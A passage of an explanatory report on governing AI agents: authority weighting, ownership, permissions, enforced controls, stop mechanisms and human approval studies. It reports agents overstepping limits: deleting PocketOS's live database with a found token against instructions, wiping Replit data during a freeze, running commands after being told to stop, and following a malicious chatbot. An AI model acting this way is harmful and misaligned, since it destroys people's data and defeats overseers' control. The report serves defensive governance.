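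Managers choose a weight for each of the four penalties, so the model does not decide how cautious the organisation should be. Belief-at-Risk is Dixon's measure of how dangerous it is to rely on the AI at that moment:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the organisation's uncertainty about current conditions, from 0 to 1. D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs. Since the score multiplies Belief-at-Risk by α, uncertainty carries no penalty when the AI has no authority. Oddly, Belief-at-Risk falls to zero when the organisation is certain of the conditions, even if it is certain of a crisis. The other terms would then have to restrain the AI.

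The model also takes the AI's track record and stated confidence as inputs. When Dixon changed only the stated confidence, α did not change. This follows almost automatically from the design, because the score does not include confidence, but it is useful that an AI system cannot gain authority just by sounding sure.

Dixon simulated an investment fund 500 times in each of four scenarios. The table shows average annual growth.

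| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the model reduced the fund's largest fall from about 35% to 12.5%, but with a good AI it gave up a large part of the gains. With a bad AI, the fund would have done better to ignore the AI entirely.

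Dixon also compared the model with five simpler rules, such as giving the AI a fixed amount of authority. The model had the highest governance score in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulls decisions strongly towards the reference process scored highest. But Dixon's model was designed to maximise much the same things that the governance score measures, which gives it an advantage over rules with other aims. On investment performance alone, the model tied for first with a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

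The results were worse on historical market data. Dixon measured them by the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility. When the AI was unreliable, the model scored 0.99 and the AI alone 0.83. When the AI was highly reliable, the model scored 0.39 and the AI alone 1.56. In another test, Dixon gradually improved the AI's evidence and recommendations. The model gave the better evidence more authority, as intended, raising α from 0.26 to 0.76, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

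Dixon used simulations and stored AI outputs, and has not tried the model on agents in live use. The model would be difficult to apply to a purchasing agent, because a company either places an order or does not, while a fund can move part of the way towards the AI's recommendation. The company could use the same idea to raise or lower the agent's spending limit as the agent's record changed, but Dixon did not test that.

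### Dividing responsibility inside the organisation

The person who accepts the residual risk is only one of several people who answer for an agent. PwC Singapore has described how it divides responsibility for a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis for internal reports:

- **The use-case owner** confirms that the system meets a real business need. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
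- **The technology risk team** helps assess the risks and advises on controls, such as which data sources the agents may reach.
- **The developers**, an in-house team called the AI Factory, build and maintain the system. They also watch for changes to the underlying model and manage updates, so that users don't have to.
- **The reviewers**, who are the system's users and subject specialists, check and correct each draft before anyone relies on it.

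If the purchasing agent's deployer divided responsibility this way, it could work out who should answer for the five £9,600 orders. If the agent had no cumulative limit, the use-case owner approved it without one, and the risk team should have advised against that. If there was a limit but it failed, the developers have to explain why.

The fourth role, the reviewer, is harder to fill for the purchasing agent. A person reviews everything PwC's agents write before it is used, but nobody sees the purchasing agent's smaller orders in advance. A company that copied PwC's scheme would therefore have no reviewer for most of the agent's work. It would need to assign someone to check a sample of completed orders, as Dayos does with its automated tickets.

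Some agents may have no owner. Forvis Mazars points out that suppliers increasingly build agents into ordinary business software, so a company can start relying on one without deciding to. IMDA recommends a central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions. Such a system would at least show which listed agents have no named owner.

### Responsibility and vendors

A deployer that buys its agent depends on the vendor. IMDA suggests that the contract cover security, performance and data protection, and advises the deployer to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. Forvis Mazars adds terms that would help an assurer. The vendor should say where its model comes from, give notice of changes, supply its test evidence, and let the deployer run its own tests and audits.

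Notice of changes is especially important because the deployer's tests no longer apply once the vendor replaces the model. It should come early enough for the deployer to test the new version and refuse it if necessary.

Small customers may not be able to get such terms from a large software company, but they can still limit what the agent can access. IMDA suggests looking for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a product lacks these features, the deployer can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent. By default, MSD confines a vendor's agent to the product it comes in, because the vendor will have tested it there but perhaps not with other companies' software.

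A contract can make a vendor pay for a failure, but the deployer may still have to answer for it to customers and regulators, regardless of liability law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines in October 2026 that hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services, even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover all AI technologies and take effect on 7 October 2027.

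MAS has said less about agents in particular. In July 2026 it published a paper on what an agent in finance may do, how a system should assess its proposed actions before they take effect, and what records to keep. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the paper is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations. According to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

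### Does the named owner have real power?

A company may name the head of purchasing as the agent's owner while engineers set its permissions, a vendor chooses its model and the finance department controls the payment system. The owner would then take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Organisational economists have long distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Forvis Mazars describes a version of the problem in the second of its five maturity levels, where a project or technical owner has a title but unclear duties, and oversight largely stops after launch.

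In many organisations, the written rules about who decides differ from what people actually do, and employees quietly use their judgement to make up for it. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that agents make this gap more dangerous, because an agent has only the permissions and goals that someone gave it. Power therefore shifts towards whoever sets them, who may not appear in any list of owners.

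Shariff proposes to measure the gap by comparing documented authority with decision logs, mapping who influences whom, and holding structured interviews with staff. A separate audit would examine who controls the agent's design and permissions. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result independently, since each can spot failures the others would miss. Shariff has not yet tested the method. Requiring three confirmations could also weaken the review if each group assumes the others have looked carefully.

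A deployer can check an owner's power more simply by asking the owner, say the head of purchasing, to lower the agent's limit from £10,000 to £5,000, remove one of its permissions and stop it, and seeing whether each change takes effect and how long it takes. An owner who has to file a request and wait three days does not control the agent in an emergency. The deployer can also look up who approved the last ten changes to the agent's model, instructions and permissions. If the owner learned of most of them afterwards, the deployer should either give the owner a veto over such changes or name the people who made them as owners.

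## Which technical limits keep an agent within its authority?

A limit on an agent's authority does little unless the system enforces it. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent that ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete live data, and Railway's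 system did not ask for confirmation.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers were arriving to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Like any reasoning a model writes out, this answer may not show why the agent acted, but the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

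Several ordinary controls would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

| Control | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| A token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the deletion. |
| Keys stored where the agent cannot read them | The agent has no token to use. |
| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's session | The deletion waits for an answer. |
| A delay before deletion becomes final | PocketOS cancels the deletion. |
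| Backups that the same command cannot reach | PocketOS loses the database but restores a recent copy. |

Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but the token creation process did not make it obvious which one to pick. The narrower tokens he lists mostly restrict where they work, such as in one project or environment, and not what they can do there. If PocketOS had needed to change domains in its live environment, a token for that environment alone might still have been able to delete the database.

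Railway used to delay deletions by 48 hours only when a customer made them through its website, not when a program sent the command. It now delays both. An agent could still make the same mistake, but the customer would have two days to notice it.

### Identity and permissions

Railway treated the agent's request like one from a person or an ordinary script, because the token was valid. If each agent has its own identity, the organisation can set rules for that agent and see later what it did. IMDA recommends an identity that the agent can prove cryptographically, with a record of whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents and keys. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and its systems should refuse any key that is not listed.

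A registry alone would not have protected PocketOS, because the token was genuine and PocketOS would presumably have listed it. Giving an agent its own identity limits what it can do only if it cannot obtain someone else's credentials.

The standards for agent identity are also unfinished. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for November on NIST's next steps. IMDA points out that login systems are generally built for a single individual, so they work badly for an agent that serves several people with different rights or creates further agents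 to do parts of its work.

Once an agent has an identity, the deployer must decide which permissions to give it. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation, for example, may not need to search the web.

Permissions should also expire. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend replacing long-lived keys with ones that stop working when the job is complete, and granting extra rights only when the agent needs them. If PocketOS's token had expired once the domain change was done, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it.

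Checking permissions only when an agent starts up is also risky. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on an approval it received at the start. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use the agent to reach customer accounts, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system checked permissions again at each request, it could refuse the attacker's requests.

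Least privilege can make an agent less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. But it limits an agent that talks to the public to a selected dataset. This restriction reduces the danger from outsiders, but a mistake by one of the internal agents could still spread widely.

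### The rights of the person behind the agent

An agent that works for a user should not be able to do things the user cannot. Otherwise, a junior employee could get confidential records or make forbidden changes by asking the agent. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to a company's computers. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the person who asked had no right to delete them.

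To stop people from using an agent to exceed their own authority, the system can permit an action only if both the agent and the user are entitled to take it. Suppose a purchasing agent can place orders of up to £10,000, but the employee using it can place orders of only up to £2,000. The agent's limit for that employee should be £2,000. If a director with a limit of £50,000 uses the same agent, the limit should still be £10,000.

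The property company City Developments Limited had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test such boundaries in an internal agent, using seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those users were not allowed to see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel compared the answers with those that authorised users received. IMDA's summary describes the method but does not report how often the boundaries held.

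The user's rights are only an upper limit on what an agent may do. The owner of a cloud account can usually delete everything in it, so this limit would not have protected PocketOS if the agent was acting for the owner. The agent needed much narrower permissions than the owner's.

### Fixed rules and instructions

IMDA prefers fixed rules to prompts. Under that approach, if an agent must not change a database, the deployer should give it read-only access instead of telling it not to write. If the agent must follow steps in a certain order, the workflow should enforce that order. Crane drew the same lesson from the deletion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

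A freeze on changes is only an instruction if the agent can still write to the database. In the earlier Replit case, the user had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent still wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Google and several Singapore government agencies found similar weaknesses when they tested agents that operate a computer screen. An agent helping people apply for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or acted as if it had to use everything it received. In another test, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the model, is a more dependable safeguard against this than a warning in the prompt.

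Fixed rules can also improve the information an agent uses. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires, but early versions relied on expired documents. The developers then labelled each document with its version and expiry date and had the system supply only current ones, rather than telling the agent to be more careful.

Some risks are hard to express as fixed rules. Harmful text, for example, can take too many forms to list, and IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best way to detect it. Because that model can also fail, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

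### Refusing, recording and stopping

A system with an approval step needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

Refusal can block legitimate work. If the only person who can approve a payroll is ill on payday, staff will not be paid. A deployer therefore needs a deputy approver and a manual way to do urgent work, or people will be tempted to switch the control off. The agencies also suggest designing agents to keep working in part when one function fails. For example, a payroll agent could finish its calculations while payments are on hold.

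The system should record what the agent did and what it tried to do. The log should be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone can detect a later change to it. One way is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it proceeds.

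A log like this can help investigators, but it does not prevent the action it records. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to tell whether it was appropriate.

Deployers also need a way to interrupt or halt an agent where necessary, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July. IMDA suggests matching the response to the alert's severity, so that a minor alert waits for a scheduled review, while a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked at it.

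A dependable stop has to work from outside the agent, by ending its process and cancelling its keys, because an agent may keep acting after a user types "stop" into a chat. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. The deployer should test this external stop during a realistic task and measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action.

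Even a good stop mechanism may be too slow. Nobody at PocketOS could have noticed, understood and stopped the deletion within nine seconds. For fast and irreversible actions, the deployer has to rely on controls that apply before the action, or on delays such as Railway's that make it reversible.

### Reviewing changes

All of these limits can become outdated. IMDA's reasons for a review include new models and tools, changes in the business or its environment, signs of poor performance and new regulatory requirements. A new model or more autonomy may require a full review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may immediately require a new risk assessment.

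The review should cover changes to the agent's environment as well as to the agent itself. PocketOS's token may have seemed harmless while only people used the computer where it was stored, but it became much more dangerous when the company introduced an agent that could search the files. A reviewer who asked which tokens the agent could read might have found it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They advise keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the deployer can return to one that worked if a new version behaves unpredictably.

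### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3 combines several of these controls. Its human resources director signs a digital credential that is valid for only one monthly payroll. The credential limits the employee records and the total payment, and sets the rates for compulsory contributions, the permitted categories of expenses and the daily allowances.

The payment ceiling is the total base salary plus a margin. If base salaries total $400,000 and the margin is 5%, the ceiling is $420,000. Suppose the agent counts a batch of expenses twice and tries to pay $435,000. The secure hardware checks the amount against the credential, blocks the payment and records the attempt. It would do the same if an attacker had manipulated the agent, because the check does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

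The margin must cover legitimate expenses, but any unused part leaves room for error. If legitimate expenses are $8,000, the agent could overpay by up to $12,000 without exceeding the ceiling. The limits on individual claims reduce this risk, but a false claim for an ordinary meal might still pass.

Terminal 3 also keeps personal data away from the AI model. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in the secure hardware, which does the sensitive calculations. The agent sees only a reference code for each employee and general reasons for any problem, such as a category of error. This protects salaries better than telling the agent to keep them confidential, because nobody can trick it into revealing data it never received. The data could still leak from another system.

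The hardware can only enforce what the director signed. If the credential still lists someone who has left the company, or the stored bank details are wrong, the payment may pass every check and still go to the wrong person.

### Independent proof before an action

A permission establishes that an agent may take an action, but not that the circumstances justify it. An agent might have permission to release software, for instance, when the software has not passed its tests. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a system that requires independent proof of such facts. The agent can plan freely but has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It must go through a central hub:

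1. The agent tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub returns a unique code for the request and a list of facts that need proof.
2. The agent asks a separate, authoritative source to confirm each fact. Each source signs its answer, together with the code and an expiry time, using a key that the agent does not have.
3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that every answer belongs to this request and that none is missing or out of date.
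4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. If they satisfy the rule, it carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

In the software example, one source confirms that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. Another confirms that two people approved the release and that all comments are resolved. A third confirms that a security scan found no serious flaws. For a prescription, the sources would be the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and the register of licensed prescribers.

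The agent cannot pass these checks by claiming that the tests passed or by reusing last week's results. But a source can sign a false statement if it is mistaken or compromised. A fact can also change after the check, as when a regulator revokes a licence. A short expiry time reduces this risk but does not remove it. The organisation still has to choose which actions need proof and write a sensible rule for each.

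The scheme takes time and money to run. If a purchasing agent raises 2,000 orders a month and each needs three confirmations, the sources must produce 6,000 signed answers a month. Someone must also build the connections and protect the signing keys. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this may be disproportionate for routine work, but doesn't measure the delay or the cost. The system is a proof of concept, so it is not yet clear how well it would work in a large organisation. It also works only if the agent has no other way to take the action. A similar hub at PocketOS would not have stopped the agent from using a powerful token stored in an unrelated file.

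### GovTech's phased rollout

A deployer can also limit the damage from faulty controls by introducing an agent gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding assistants. After testing them for common failures and attacks, it released Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode to its own staff in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026.

In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, because the agency could train this smaller group. They could use the assistants only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. They also could not connect the assistants to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

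GovTech set up central logging and tested a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment. It also had testers attack these safeguards to see whether they worked. The second phase, which was beginning in mid-2026, extends the assistants to developers at other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the new connections first, starting with the design tool Figma.

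GovTech loosened some controls after the first phase. Users can now choose an isolated environment in which an agent runs some commands without asking for approval each time, so people have fewer commands to review. The agency also replaced a complicated local setup with the assistants' built-in isolation and a managed gateway. These changes may make developers more willing to follow the rules, but they rely more on the isolation.

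IMDA's account gives no incident counts and no threshold that GovTech had to meet before expanding. Without a threshold, a rollout can move forward just because time has passed and nothing has obviously gone wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or revoke an agent's access.

### Bad decisions within the limits

None of these controls can ensure that an agent makes good decisions within its permissions. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 300 chairs at £30 each for an office that needs only 30. These controls would not catch the mistake, because the agent's identity is valid, the supplier is on the approved list, the £9,000 total is within the agent's £10,000 limit, and the log is complete.

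The company could add a rule about quantities or an alert for unusual orders. IMDA gives the example of requiring approval when an agent chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median. Such checks can catch unusual decisions, but not a poor choice that looks normal, such as choosing the worse of two suppliers at an ordinary price.

A badly chosen goal can cause the same problem. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime. It might turn off security updates because they require a restart. If the agent has permission to manage updates, an access check will not stop it.

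Independent proof does not solve this either. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could meet every condition for an action and take it for the wrong reason, or pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. He compares this to a doctor who follows the correct procedure but prescribes a drug for an illegitimate purpose. The procedure can confirm the patient's record and the doctor's licence, but someone still has to judge whether the patient should have the drug.

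## Does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Nearly every published set of principles relies on a person to approve an agent's most serious actions. This approval catches a mistake only if the person notices it. Someone who knows that an office needs only 30 chairs would stop an order for 300, but in recent experiments people often missed the agent's mistakes. In one experiment, they approved a dangerous command about six times out of seven.

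One reason human approval can miss an agent's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to correct it if they believed an AI system, rather than another person, had made the error. Another reason is the effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

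Approval fatigue is a different problem, caused by repetition. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may approve the next one by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can go on long before a failure gets through, so an organisation may not know that its reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

### One dangerous command

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real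 one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved and missed only six that people had refused.

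Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers might also have been more careful at work, where they would have to deal with a deleted database themselves. But even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands there, they would still approve almost half of them.

### Code that passes its tests

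People who review finished work see more than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed them in the other two despite containing a hidden error. The researchers had warned the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

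The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or about 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would not have helped much. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, but both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

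A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. These numbers are small, but a company probably shouldn't count on a past incident to keep its reviewers alert.

### Biased shortlists

Reviewers can also adopt an AI system's preferences without noticing. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job candidates in a total of 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

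Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience did not prevent this. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, so a short exercise may help somewhat.

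Professionals can have the same problem. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The staff were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, is more encouraging. It found that recruiters removed some of the bias when they reviewed an AI's recommendations. The recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 for fairness, where higher is fairer, and 0.791 after review. Recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813. The results were fairest when recruiters reviewed the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

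### Training and explanations

Training is a common remedy, but trained people can still follow wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone in the trial had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

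Explanations can make people's decisions less accurate. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), cites a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

More detail about an agent's work does not necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with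 it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

A case-specific warning seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, with 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and a green light for a wrong answer could make things worse.

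### How often users approve, reject and interrupt

Records from live use fit these experiments, although they cannot show which approvals were mistakes. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate would be sensible if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and they are easier to understand. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, so some rejections probably have nothing to do with errors.

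Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. Blockchain News reports figures from another Anthropic study, in which users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, similarly found that people step back as their confidence in an agent grows. One practitioner felt that following an agent too closely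 defeats the purpose of using it. These findings don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

### The remedies in Singapore's framework

IMDA acknowledges both automation bias and fatigue, and its first remedy is to ask for approval less often but at the right points. It recommends checkpoints for three kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
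- **Irreversible actions**, such as sending a payment or permanently deleting data.
- **Unusual actions**, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.

Users can add checkpoints of their own, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

The request should be short and make the risk clear, since few people will work through a long log. A confidence score may help. If the agent is proposing a plan, the reviewer may need to edit it, not just accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the reviewer to write a reason before either approving or rejecting. If only a rejection needs a reason, approval becomes the easier choice, and the data-labelling experiment suggests that more errors will get through.

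IMDA also recommends that reviewers know the subject and learn how agents typically fail. Besides tracking override rates and response times, organisations should look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

#### Tencent's CodeBuddy

The Chinese technology company Tencent applies some of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a particular project or command. Users and organisations can relax the rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems or sensitive data.

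CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in ordinary language. For example, it describes one long database command as making a compressed backup and leaving the original unchanged. It can also ask for approval again, such as when a developer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file.

This should reduce fatigue, but the permanent permissions are a weak point, because a developer tired of requests has a reason to make those permissions broad. The explanations also have to be accurate. A user who can't read the command can't tell if the explanation is wrong, much like the participant who trusted the shopping log. IMDA's account doesn't report how many bad commands CodeBuddy's users catch.

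#### X0PA's recruitment system

Recruiters who use X0PA's agents make the final decision. They see each candidate's matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override the ranking. X0PA trains them to expect certain mistakes. For example, its interview agents may not fully capture a candidate's communication style, and its evaluations are less certain when there is little data about a candidate. Recruiters' feedback can help improve the system.

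The hiring experiment gives some reason to doubt these safeguards. Wilson and colleagues' participants also had the final say, but they followed biased recommendations. A persuasive rationale could make a poor ranking harder to question. Recruiters who mostly accept the ranking will also give feedback that mostly confirms it, whether or not it was right.

X0PA could learn more by having recruiters assess some candidates before seeing the scores. If their choices change a great deal after they see them, the ranking influences decisions more than the written process suggests.

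### Why the override rate misleads

Careful and careless reviewers can have the same override rate. An organisation will probably still look at this rate first to check whether its reviewers are paying attention, because it is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 12 of the wrong requests and 10 of the sound ones has an override rate of 2.2%, and so does a careless reviewer who rejects 22 requests at random.

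Both reviewers have an override rate of 2.2%. The careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The careless one catches 22 × 20/1,000 = 0.44 errors on average, and has about a 64% chance of catching none.

A higher rate isn't necessarily better either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 requests would reject about 9 wrong ones and 98 sound ones.

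| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 20 | Sound requests rejected, out of 980 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Random | 0.4 on average | 21.6 on average | 2.2% |
| Performs like the *EduPanel* experts | 9 | 98 | 10.7% |

The third reviewer overrides the agent almost five times as often as the careful reviewer but catches fewer errors, and would delay a lot of legitimate work.

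A low override rate may have nothing to do with reviewers' attention. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Training advisers to spot errors better would not have changed what those managers allowed.

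Response times can help identify approvals that were too quick for a proper review. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop*, a vendor's guide, suggests comparing the number of recorded reviews with the time available for them. Someone who approved 400 requests in two hours had an average of 18 seconds for each, which might be enough to check a file name but not a contract. A long response time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Counting clicks or keystrokes could be even more misleading. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a hidden error (62%) than when they missed it (43%), possibly because they were reading.

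### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors would separate the careful reviewer from the random one. The organisation can run the test like this:

1. Write some wrong requests that resemble real ones, such as an order with an extra zero or a payment to a supplier's old account.
2. Mix them into the ordinary queue at random times, including late in a shift. Add some requests that are known to be sound.
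3. Make sure that approving a planted error does nothing. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw.
4. Count what share of the planted errors each reviewer stops, and what share of the sound requests each one rejects.

The sound requests are necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

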